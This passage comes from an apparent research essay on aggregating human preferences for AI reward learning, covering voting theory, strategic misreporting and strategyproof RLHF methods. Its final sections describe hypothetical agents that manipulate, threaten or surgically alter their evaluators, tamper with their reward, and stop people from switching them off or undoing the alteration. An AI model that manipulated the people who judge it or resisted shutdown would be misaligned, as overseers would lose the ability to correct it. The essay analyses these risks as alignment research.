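Giving a reward model richer features can also expose disagreements that no set of scores can represent. Majority preferences can run in a cycle, as they did when Ann, Ben and Cara each ranked three futures in a different order, and any scores must then get at least one pair wrong. If the features can't distinguish two of the responses, the model can't detect the cycle, but it also misses a real difference between those responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves that the total error splits into a part from cycles and a part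 from missed differences. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the error was often lowest with a medium number of features. Average ratings never form a cycle, because each response has one average, so this difficulty comes from collecting comparisons instead of ratings.

### Counting only who wins

The simplest repair is the sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues, which changes one part of the fitting procedure. It ignores the size of the gap between two responses' scores and rewards the model only for scoring the chosen response higher. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted scores then rank each pair as the majority does, as far as the majorities are consistent with one another.

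Majority choice between two responses matches their ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as likely as an equal deviation in the other. Two responses with the same average then split the evaluators evenly, and raising one response's average gives it a majority.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model summaries of real people's answers to a long survey, and asked it how likely each person would be to prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities they calculated a list of preference weights for each simulated person, and treated the average list as the correct answer. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the standard fit's weights were about 63 degrees from that average, and the sign estimator's were 41 degrees from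 it. The standard fit ranked roughly 13 per cent of pairs wrongly, and the sign estimator under 8 per cent. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some violations of it.

The sign estimator would still choose A in the first example, where the majority prefers A by a little and the minority prefers B by a lot. The method would not help there because its assumption rules out that kind of asymmetry.

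### Asking each person for more

A second approach is to collect more than one comparison from each person. With only one, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between people with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in some linear models, under mild conditions. Developers could then maximise the average or any other combination of people's utilities, including one that favours the worst off.

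The population with the passionate minority shows why a second question helps. If each person compares the minority's favourite with two other responses, almost everyone in the minority picks it both times, and about 14 per cent of the majority do so by chance. It therefore wins both comparisons for 31 per cent of people, while any other response wins both of its comparisons for only 25 per cent. Every pair still splits evenly, so the favourite can be identified only by looking at each person's answers together.

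Developers would have to track which answers came from the same person and use that information. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons don't improve the worst case for any rule that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability when that response loses to every rival. Standard reward learning and Nash learning are both such rules.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also identify their preferences almost completely, under suitable conditions. Response time is another possible signal, since a slow choice may mean that the person finds the responses about equally good. All these methods infer strength of preference indirectly. Asking for ratings, as Hibbard does, is more direct but brings back the problem that people use the scale differently.

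### Learning from preferences without scores

Nash learning instead looks for a policy whose responses evaluators prefer, on average, at least half the time when comparing them with those of any other policy. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the policy always gives that response. It mixes several responses when majority preferences run in a cycle.

The proof that its distortion is at most D is short. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

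σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β × (u ÷ 4 − m × v), where m = (σ(β) − ½) ÷ β.

Let u be an evaluator's utility from the Nash policy's response, and v her utility from the response of the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy loses to no other policy, so the left-hand side can't be negative when averaged over evaluators and responses. A quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least m times the highest possible average. This means the highest possible average is at most D = 1 ÷ (4m) times the Nash policy's average.

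No method does better in the worst case with one comparison per person, but the guarantee weakens as people become more consistent. If they always choose the response they rate higher, D is infinite. In the first example, A beats B, so Nash learning would always give A.

The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to groups that may overlap, by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. For each group, they took the average rating of the best single mix of coffees for that group and divided it by the average rating of what the group received. They limited how far any mix could depart from an even one. In the worst-served group, this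 ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.08 under their method and 1.12 when coffees were chosen at random. Nash learning therefore served the worst-served group less well than random choice did, although it raised the average for the whole population.

They also had a language model play sixteen kinds of reader and rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-group ratio was 1.36 under Nash learning, 1.07 under their method and 1.74 for a random answer. Neither experiment trained a language model, and the main tests in both assumed perfectly consistent choices.

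Serving different groups differently works for coffee and for many chatbot questions. It is much less useful for an agent like Hibbard's, which brings about one future for everybody. If some people want a valley dammed and others want it left dry, the agent can't satisfy both groups.

### Majority labels, written principles and public input

Developers' methods often discard more information than the basic theory assumes. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce several people's judgments of a pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model, so a 51 to 49 split is treated the same as a unanimous vote. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. Among A, B and the slightly worse copy of B, the Borda rule chooses B, but the Copeland rule chooses A because a majority prefers A to each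 of the others.

Some developers also give evaluators written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first asked people to judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It later developed Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the comparisons. The list makes the intended standard public and open to criticism, unlike a reward model fitted to thousands of unexplained choices. But pooled comparisons remain part of the process, and these accounts do not measure how much they shape a current model's behaviour.

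Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating each principle as a voter. Unanimity is then realistic, because there may be only a few principles and they will often agree. A reward model that reversed a unanimous preference could score one response above another that was more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

Recording only which response is better on each principle also loses how much better it is. Suppose one response is slightly more helpful and slightly more honest than another, but far more dangerous. If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness count equally, the dangerous response wins two votes to one. Developers could give harmlessness more weight, but then they would be deciding how to trade one value against another.

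Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the list of principles itself, which comes from an earlier round of combining people's views. Someone also has to use discretion when the principles conflict. One response is to consult the public. A 2024 paper by Saffron Huang and colleagues describes Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to align a language model. A consultation can give standing to people who would never work as annotators. But the organisers still have to decide whom to invite, how to merge the proposals and what to do when two popular principles conflict, so they face the same choices about standing, measurement and aggregation as the designer of an averaged utility function.

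## When evaluators misreport

The methods described so far assume that evaluators report what they think. A strategic report is a rating or comparison that misstates the evaluator's view to change the result, and Cara has a reason to make one. If everyone rates honestly, future P averages 0.60 and future Q averages 0.55, so the agent brings about P, which Cara rates at 0.1. If she reports 0 for P and 1 for Q instead of her true ratings of 0.1 and 0.55, P's mean falls to 0.567 and Q's rises to 0.70, so the agent brings about Q. By their true ratings, Cara gains 0.45, Ann loses 0.35 and Ben loses 0.25.

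A rule is strategyproof if no evaluator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The example shows that averaging is not. (Baum uses "manipulation" more widely, for anything people do to shift society's combined values.)

False answers are not always strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no real opinion to report, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that people's inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful. A strategyproof rule does not help, because it only gives people a reason to report views they already have.

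### How exaggeration turns an average into a vote

Ann and Ben can exaggerate too. If all three evaluators give 1 to the future they prefer and 0 to the other, P wins by 0.667 to 0.333. The average then works as a majority vote, as it does under range normalisation with only two options.

P would also have won with honest ratings, so exaggeration does no harm in this case, but it changes the decision about the dam. With honest ratings, the dam loses because the villager whose home would flood is harmed far more than the other two evaluators benefit. If all three exaggerate, the dam wins by 0.667 to 0.333 and the village floods. Ratings were supposed to improve on votes by recording how strongly people feel, and exaggeration removes that information.

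The concave transformation no longer protects the villager either. The square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, so if everybody reports only those two numbers, the square-root rule also gives a majority vote. Maximin does worse, because anyone can give a future the lowest possible score by rating it at 0. If Ann does this to Q and Cara does it to P, both futures score 0 and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

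With three or more futures, an evaluator's best report also depends on what she expects other people to report. Suppose Cara rates a third future, R, at 1. She should report 1 for Q if she expects a close contest between P and Q, to help Q beat P, but 0 for Q if she expects the contest to be between Q and R. This gives an advantage to anyone who can afford good opinion polls.

### What the cap limits

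Hibbard restricts evaluations to between 0 and 1, which limits how much one person can change the result by lying. With n evaluators, she can move a future's mean by at most 1/n. She can push one future up and another down, so she can change the gap between them by at most 2/n, which is negligible with eight billion evaluators.

A bloc of k people out of n can move each mean by up to k/n. Suppose P leads Q by 0.05 in a large population. Each person who shares Cara's ratings and exaggerates as she does narrows the gap by 0.55 ÷ n, so about 9 per cent of the population can overturn the result. They don't need to coordinate, because each of them has the same reason to exaggerate. The groups that Feffer and colleagues modelled also have this reason.

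An uncapped mean has no such limit. If Q's mean rating across eight billion people is 0.05 below P's, a single evaluator can make Q win by raising their rating of it by slightly more than 400 million points. Someone else could then raise their rating of P by a billion, and the agent would serve whoever reported the largest number.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that changing the voting rule mostly can't remove the incentive to misreport. Their theorem covers rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and pick a winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one fixed voter.

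Asking for ratings instead of rankings does not avoid the problem, because Gibbard's version covers any procedure that uses no chance, whatever people submit. If such a procedure has three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, some people will have no report that is best regardless of what everyone else does. Cara's uncertainty about how to rate Q is an example.

With only two options, the designers can prevent misreporting by holding a majority vote, which is strategyproof. Under averaging, each person's best report is always 1 for the future she prefers and 0 for the other. If the designers expect everyone to report this way, they lose nothing by holding a vote, because averaging would choose the same future.

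The theorem does not establish how often a lie succeeds, how much the liar gains, or whether people will bother to lie. A rule that can be manipulated only in very rare cases still counts as manipulable, just as an uncapped average does. The theorem also assumes that people may rank the options in any order, so a rule can still be strategyproof if their preferences have a known structure.

Allowing rules to use chance somewhat widens the choice of strategyproof ones. Random dictatorship, which follows one evaluator chosen at random, is strategyproof because an evaluator's report matters only if she is chosen, and then honesty serves her best. A 1977 result by Gibbard implies that no other rule based on rankings treats all voters equally, always picks a unanimous favourite and is strategyproof for every possible utility function, as Lederer (2025) explains in *Strategyproof Randomized Social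 Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*. If people may also be indifferent between options, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are "weak" random dictatorships, according to results by Hylland and Nandeibam that *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) describes.

Random dictatorship can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer to the lottery. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each rate their own favourite future at 1, the other two favourites at 0 and a compromise at 0.9. The lottery gives each of them an expected rating of 0.33, so all three would rather have the compromise, but the rule never picks it because nobody ranks it first. The rule also gives every evaluator's favourite some chance. If one person in a thousand wants a catastrophe above all else, it has a one in a thousand chance of happening.

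Lederer looks for better rules by requiring only that people with certain utility functions do best by being honest. One of these rules picks an option outright if a majority ranks it first, and otherwise draws at random from the options that somebody ranks first. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara again have different favourites, and Cara rates her own at 1, Ben's at s and Ann's at 0. If everyone is honest, her expected rating is (1 + s) ÷ 3. If she names Ben's favourite as her own, it wins by majority and her rating is s. Honesty is better for her as long as s is below 0.5.

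The rule therefore suits people with one clear favourite. Lederer also proves that if voters may be almost indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof rule can be much more decisive than random dictatorship, unless it sometimes picks an option when everyone prefers the same alternative. An agent that searches an enormous range of futures will nearly always find close rivals to anybody's favourite, so the rule is of little use to Hibbard.

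### Paying people to be honest

Charging people money is another way around the theorem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to adapt Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms to training language models. A VCG mechanism charges each person for the loss her report causes everyone else. Cara's exaggeration switches the agent from P to Q and lowers Ann's and Ben's ratings by a total of 0.60. If she had to pay the equivalent of 0.60 for a change worth 0.45 to her, she would do better to be honest.

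The survey also covers "truth serums" and related schemes, which use payments to elicit honest opinions when nobody can yet check the right answer. These could work well for annotators who want to earn money and have no stake in the model. They are less promising for evaluators who care about the result, since a committed activist might give up the fee. VCG charges have a further drawback for an agent that is supposed to count everyone equally, because the same charge could ruin Cara and be trivial to a billionaire.

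### False comparisons

Evaluators who compare responses can't exaggerate a score, but they can pick the response they like less. In the earlier Borda example, B ranked first with a score of 0.70, against 0.60 for A, because everyone preferred B to C, its slightly worse copy. Suppose the 60 per cent who prefer A to B claim to prefer C to B. B then wins only 40 per cent of its comparisons with C, so its score falls to 0.40. C's score rises to 0.50, and A ranks first with its score unchanged at 0.60. A would still rank first if only just over a third of its supporters lied.

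In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse such lies in general. In their model, each of k evaluators compares n fixed pairs of responses. An evaluator's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and she chooses between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A dishonest evaluator picks a false set of weights and answers as someone with those weights would. A training method is strategyproof if answering with her true weights gives an evaluator at least as much expected utility as answering with any false weights, whatever data the others supply. The developers want the policy with the highest average utility across evaluators.

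Even methods built for groups with diverse preferences fail this test. One such method maximises the utility of the worst-off evaluator. Suppose response a is worth 1/2 to each of two evaluators, while b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. The method picks a, because its lowest value, 1/2, is higher than b's, 3/8. But if the first evaluator answers as if a were worth 0 to her, the method picks b and she gains 1/4.

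A single liar can also ruin the result of a method that adds up everyone's estimated utilities. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, with numbers added here, there are eleven evaluators, and each one's weight vector has a length of at most 1.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.990, 0, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.995 |
| True value to each of ten evaluators (weights 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.099 | 0 |
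| True value to the eleventh (weights 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Value the eleventh claims (weights 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.995 |

With honest reports, the totals are 0.99 for a and 0.1 for b, so the method picks a. Nobody cares about the third feature, but b has a lot of it, so the eleventh evaluator claims to care only about that feature. The reported totals become 0.990 for a and 0.995 for b, and the method picks b. True total utility falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and making the second feature of b smaller can bring the true total as close to zero as we like.

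The lie works only because the ten honest evaluators care so little that their combined stake is smaller than what one person may claim under the cap. If each of them had a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, a would have a total of 9.9 and the liar would fail. Hibbard's cap has the same limit, since one evaluator can override many others only if those others give the two futures close ratings.

### The price of a strategyproof method

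Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k evaluators, any strategyproof method reaches only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. Each response has its own feature, so evaluators can rank the responses in any order. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it either always picks one evaluator's favorite response or chooses between two fixed responses.

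Suppose the method always picks Ann's favourite response. In the worst case, that response is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anybody else, while her second choice is worth almost 1 to her and is everyone else's favourite. With k evaluators, the method gets a total of about 1 when it could have got about k. With 100 evaluators, that is about 1 per cent of the possible total. A method that always chooses between the same two responses can do even worse, since everybody may dislike both.

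Randomizing doesn't improve this bound. When each evaluator has a different favourite but all share a second choice that is nearly as good, as in the compromise example, random dictatorship achieves about 1/k of the best total.

The bound describes the worst-case set of preferences. It applies only if developers assume nothing about what people want or what the model can do, so a method must assume something about one of these to do better.

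### What the median resists and what it ignores

The median is the middle value when we put the reports in order. P's ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a median of 0.8, and Q's median is 0.55. If Cara reports 0 for P and 1 for Q, neither median changes and the agent still picks P.

For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how badly off Cara is. If her true ratings were 0 for P and 1 for Q, because P would be torture for her and Q bliss, Q would have the higher average, but P would still have the higher median. The dam would also go ahead under the median, since its median rating is 0.6, against 0.5 for the untouched valley.

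Taking the median rating of each future isn't strategyproof, though. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rate one future at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and another at 0.2, 0.65 and 0.5. The first wins with a median of 0.6 to the second's 0.5. Ben slightly prefers the second. If he reports 0 for the first, its median drops to 0.1 and the second wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by taking medians of the weights that people give to features. Their method has four steps:

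1. Estimate each evaluator's weights from her comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that are plausible given her limited data.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across evaluators, allowing for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

The method makes the strong assumption that developers can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. If the features are length and formality, for example, the model must be able to give both long and short answers in either a formal or a casual style. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. In effect, evaluators vote on each feature separately. Someone who wants longer answers gains nothing by exaggerating how much she wants them, because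 only the sign of the median matters.

This argument makes the method exactly strategyproof if developers know the reported weights. In practice they estimate them, and an error can flip the sign of a median, which leaves a small opening for lies. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with high probability, an evaluator can gain at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k ÷ δ)) ÷ n).

Here d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and κ is larger when the evaluator's comparisons provide little information about some of the policies the developers could choose. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per person halves the limit.

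They also bound how far the policy falls short of the highest average utility, whether evaluators are honest or follow whatever strategy is always best for them. The bound has two parts. One comes from using medians instead of means and shrinks as 1 ÷ √k, where k is the number of evaluators. The other comes from limited data and grows as k ÷ √n, where n is the number of comparisons from each evaluator. Doubling the number of evaluators therefore requires about four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep this second part from growing.

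The proof of the first part rests on the doubtful assumption that the median of many people's weights is close to their mean. This fails if opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60 per cent of evaluators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent give it 1. The mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many evaluators there are, so the method minimises a feature that it would maximise if it used the mean. The welfare guarantee is sound only if weights are spread about evenly on both sides of the mean, which excludes cases where a minority cares far more than the majority.

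Other researchers also settle for limiting the gain from lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite response. The method limits what a group can gain in equilibrium, and every group does best to name its true favourite. Developers can also test a system by searching for profitable lies. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe training neural networks to run auctions this way, with a penalty for the largest gain the search finds. They warn that a weak search misses the most profitable lies, so an auction can look strategyproof in training but fail against a bidder who searches harder.

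### Voting question by question

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) leave aside how to estimate preferences and ask which rules work once developers have everyone's reported weights. Their main idea is to describe a model by its impact, a list of how much more of each feature its choices deliver than choosing by coin toss would.

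Suppose a model allocates kidneys, and the features are years of life gained and years already spent waiting. In one case, the first patient would gain ten more years than the second but has waited two years less. If the model picks the first patient 90 per cent of the time, 40 points above chance, the case contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 years gained and 0.4 × −2 = −0.8 years of waiting. In another case, the first patient would gain one more year and has waited three years longer, and the model picks that patient 70 per cent of the time. This case contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 years gained and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 years of waiting. Averaged over the two cases, the impact is 2.1 years gained and −0.1 years of waiting.

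An evaluator's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. Someone who gives a weight of 1 to years gained and 2 to waiting gets 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9. Someone who cares only about waiting gets −0.1, so coin tosses would suit her slightly better. Because welfare is a weighted sum, finding the best model for any mixture of people is a standard optimisation problem.

The approach also reveals a family of strategyproof rules. Developers can hold a separate vote on each question the model will face, counting only which side each person takes. Voting for the side she prefers never hurts a voter, and her total welfare is the sum of her welfare on each question, so she cannot gain by conceding one question to win another. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to rules that must handle every possible ranking of the overall results,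 including the rankings of people who want one decision only if another goes a certain way.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family if the model draws a new evaluator for each question. Developers can implement it without storing thousands of personal models, because a single model that varies its answers can give each person the same expected welfare as random dictatorship would, or arbitrarily close to it.

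Training on pooled human feedback is similar. If the training questions match those the model will face, its impact is the same as if it answered each question by copying a randomly chosen evaluator. When evaluators always choose what they prefer, and each supplies the same share of the answers to every question, this is random dictatorship and therefore strategyproof, meaning that no evaluator can gain by misreporting. When their choices are noisy, an evaluator can gain by exaggerating. Someone who mildly prefers one kind of answer, and would honestly choose it 62 per cent of the time, gets more of what she wants by choosing it every time.

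This differs from the Borda example, in which A's supporters gained by lying even though everyone chose consistently, because developers use the scores differently in the two cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model will face the same kinds of pairs as in training and answer with some randomness, so people who claim to prefer C to B will sometimes get C when they wanted B. In the Borda example, developers use the scores only to find the top response, so the lie doesn't hurt A's supporters.

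### The cost on real preferences

In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible welfare. This happens when a few people feel strongly and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. To see how it does in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to people's choices in four datasets and compared random dictatorship with the model that maximises average welfare.

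| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment (language model responses) | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue (charitable food distribution) | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on each side of a question. A margin of 0.66 means that the average question splits people 83 to 17. Random dictatorship loses less when people agree more. The last column shows how well the fitted weights predicted choices not used in the fitting. For the Moral Machine, they did little better than guessing, so its welfare figure deserves less trust. The food dataset has only 19 participants.

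These losses are far smaller than the worst case, but they are still a lot to give up for honesty. The participants also had no particular reason to lie, so the results show how much is lost by using a strategyproof rule, but not how much damage the rule would prevent. A developer who expects little lying might reasonably prefer the average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider limits on harm to individuals. Some of the 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment would be worse off under each of the average, pooled feedback and random dictatorship than if decisions were made by coin toss. Developers can instead maximise average welfare while ensuring that nobody falls below a chosen floor. This amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Raising the floor lowers the average, and a small number of people account for most of the reduction.

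Floors protect a villager better than a majority vote does, but they bring back a reason to lie. Someone above the floor could gain extra weight by reporting preferences that put her below it.

### Do model humans escape the problem?

In Hibbard's design, the ratings come from model humans, so no real person can submit a false one. But an accurate simulation of Cara will exaggerate if the real Cara would. She would know what the ratings are for, because Hibbard wants developers to be open about the system's architecture and purpose.

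The setting makes some lies harder, because model Cara sees one future at a time and doesn't know how others have rated it or which futures it competes with, so she can't tell when to support a compromise. But she can still exaggerate crudely by giving 1 to any future better than the one she expects and 0 to any that is worse. If everyone did this, the average would show how many people thought a future was better than the one they expected, but almost nothing about how much better they thought it was.

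People also might not bother to misreport. One evaluator among eight billion loses almost nothing by answering honestly, and many people would probably do so out of habit or principle. The larger risk comes from parties, churches and governments that teach millions of followers to answer in extremes. Simulations of those followers would then answer in extremes too.

The agent might detect the exaggeration, since it has observed how Cara lives as well as what she says, and faking years of daily behaviour is much harder than overstating a number. But Hibbard's equations use only the number that the model human gives. He writes that "we do not know how to" get people's values out of the learned model in any other way.

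Designers could have the agent ask model Cara in a simulated setting where she believes her answer has no effect, so that she has no reason to exaggerate. But this means deceiving the simulation, which is in tension with Hibbard's demand for openness, and someone who thinks her answer doesn't matter may give it little thought. The agent could also correct her ratings when her behaviour suggests that she is exaggerating, but it would then be overruling what she said based on its own theory of what she meant. If P really would be torture for her, her honest ratings of 0 and 1 would look the same as exaggerated ones.

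## When the agent changes its evaluators

An evaluator who misreports can move the average only a little, but the agent can move it much further by changing the evaluators. Evaluator alteration is any action by the agent that changes what people value, and so what they would report. Examples include performing brain surgery on people and showing them carefully chosen news for years.

Under Equation 7.7, the agent can raise its utility by changing people's values, because each model human rates a future by the values she would hold once that future had arrived. Suppose the agent brings about P and alters Cara so that she loves it. Ann and Ben still rate it at 0.9 and 0.8, but Cara now rates it at 1.0 instead of 0.1, so the mean rises from 0.60 to 0.90. To get the same result without altering her, the agent would have to give Cara the best life she can imagine, which may be much harder.

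### Early warnings

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed a design with the same flaw. Machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour. He later conceded that such a machine might alter people so that they expressed more happiness. A drawing in his book shows an AI earning its reward by working for someone, then operating on that person's brain so that the reward no longer depends on the work.

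He credits the warning to two other researchers. In 2005 Marcus Hutter discussed the possibility that an advanced AI rewarded by humans would manipulate or threaten them. His main example was AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn to maximise reward in any computable environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) again lists manipulating or threatening a teacher among the things AIXI might do. Daniel Dewey generalised the point in *Learning What to Value* (2011), which argues that maximising reward is a different goal from any that humans have. An agent built to maximise reward may rearrange its surroundings to produce rewards, whether or not this achieves anybody's goals.

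*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and argues that tampering is the optimal policy for a sufficiently capable reward maximiser. By tampering, such an agent could collect the maximum reward at every moment, instead of only when it satisfied a request. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off or undoing the tampering. An agent that used equation 7.7 would have the same reason to stop anyone from changing Cara back.

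### The current-values rule

Hibbard's remedy, which he first proposed in 2012, is to score future outcomes by the values evaluators hold now. The book's version takes five equations. Most of the notation is the same as in equation 7.7, with these additions:

- h_m is the agent's record up to the moment when it learned its current model, q.
- h_x is the record up to the moment whose values count.
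- z_x is one course of events in the simulated world that fits h_x.

Equation 7.9 separates the person who judges from the future she is judging:

u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z_x) w(z″) ÷ Σ P(z″ | z_x)

In equation 7.7, z″ was a continuation of the future z′, but here it is a continuation of z_x, in which the model human explores the world of z′ and then gives her number, w(z″). Suppose z′ is the future in which the agent has altered Cara, and the agent is unsure what she is like today. With probability 0.75, today's Cara would be horrified by that future and would always answer 0. With probability 0.25, she is milder and would answer 0.1 on half of the runs and 0.3 on the other half. Equation 7.9 gives a rating of 0 for the horrified Cara and 0.2 for the milder one.

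Equation 7.10 combines these ratings, weighting each by the probability that it describes the real Cara:

u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z_x | h_x, q) u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′))

The sum runs over every z_x that fits the record. Cara's rating is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

Equation 7.11 averages across people as before:

u_q(h′, z′, h_x) = Σ u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)) ÷ |D|

If Ann and Ben rate the altered future at 0.9 and 0.8, its mean is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.583.

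Equation 7.12 allows for the agent's uncertainty about which future it is in:

u(h_m, h_x, h′) = Σ P(z′ | h′, q) u_q(h′, z′, h_x)

Suppose the agent's record h′ would leave a 10 per cent chance that the alteration had failed and that Cara was unchanged in P. The value is then 0.9 × 0.583 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.585. The function's three arguments specify the model of the world, the people who judge and the future they judge.

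Equation 7.13 makes the judges the people of today, by setting h_x equal to h_m:

u(h_m, h′) = u(h_m, h_m, h′)

The agent can still change what Cara will value, but this no longer changes the values used to score the result. Altering her raises the total only if the altered future looks better to people as they are now. The rule therefore allows changes that people welcome. If Cara wants to be rid of a phobia, she can give a high rating to a future in which the agent has cured her.

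### What averaging does to the rule

The altered future scores 0.583 and ordinary P scores 0.60, so the agent leaves Cara alone. But the margin is small, and Ann and Ben may benefit from the alteration. Perhaps Cara has been campaigning against P, and their lives are more pleasant once she stops.

| Evaluator | P | Cara altered, future values | Cara altered, current values | Cara altered, current values, small gains for the others |
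|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Cara | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.583 | 0.617 |

In the last column, the agent alters Cara, although she rates the result lower than anything else in the table, because Ann and Ben gain 0.10 between them and she loses 0.05. The current-values rule removes the reward for altering people as such, but it does not give anyone a veto over being altered. Under an average, the agent weighs Cara's objection to having her mind changed against other people's gains, like any other loss.

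The rule protects unhappy people least. Cara rates P at 0.1, so altering her can lower her rating by at most 0.1, whereas altering Ann against her will could lower hers by 0.9. In a population of a million, a gain of slightly more than one ten-millionth in each other person's rating would outweigh Cara's maximum loss. People who give low ratings are also the most likely to be protesting.

A concave transformation helps somewhat. If the agent averages the square roots of the ratings, ordinary P scores 0.720 and the last column of the table scores 0.707, so the agent doesn't alter Cara. But if Ann's rating rises to 1.0 and Ben's to 0.9, altering Cara scores 0.724, so the agent does it.

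Ann and Ben might also object on Cara's behalf and lower their own ratings, but only if they know what happened to her. On a short visit, they might notice only that she is cheerful. Even today's Cara might be fooled. If she met her smiling future self and answered 0.6 instead of 0.05, the mean would be 0.767, and the agent would alter her even if the others gained nothing. The rule ensures that the right people judge, but they can reject an alteration only if they can detect it.

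The agent also supplies the software that shows model humans the future. Designers would have to fix in advance how that software works. Otherwise the agent could raise the ratings by choosing flattering views of the future, which would influence the evaluators inside the simulation.

### Relearning what people value

Hibbard expects people to become richer, more intelligent and better educated, and their values to change as a result. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving our old values, much as we would hate to live under the prejudices of past centuries. His agent therefore relearns its model of the world from time to time, perhaps at every step, and takes its ratings from people as they are at the latest update.

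In Hibbard's design, these updates are part of the program rather than something the agent chooses. Some proofs show that an agent maximising a utility function will decline to change it, but Hibbard notes that they don't apply here because they treat the change as an action the agent evaluates. He acknowledges that letting the utility function evolve could be risky, but thinks a badly outdated one is the bigger risk.

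Relearning partly undoes the effect of the current-values rule. Once the agent has altered Cara, the next update records her rating of P as 1.0. Nobody with her old values is left to object, and restoring those values would now count as a loss. The same happens if the agent altered her by accident.

Values can also drift a long way through steps that people welcome at the time. Suppose everyone today rates their way of life at 0.60 and a slightly more sheltered one at 0.61. The agent provides the more sheltered life, and the people it shapes rate the next small step slightly higher too. After thirty updates, they may live in a way that today's evaluators would have rated at 0.2. Today's agent would not aim for that result, but each updated agent moves a little closer to it. Moral progress can follow the same pattern. A slaveholding society might have given a low rating to a future in which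 nobody accepted slavery, so earlier people's disapproval does not show that a change was bad.

### Agents that see the update coming

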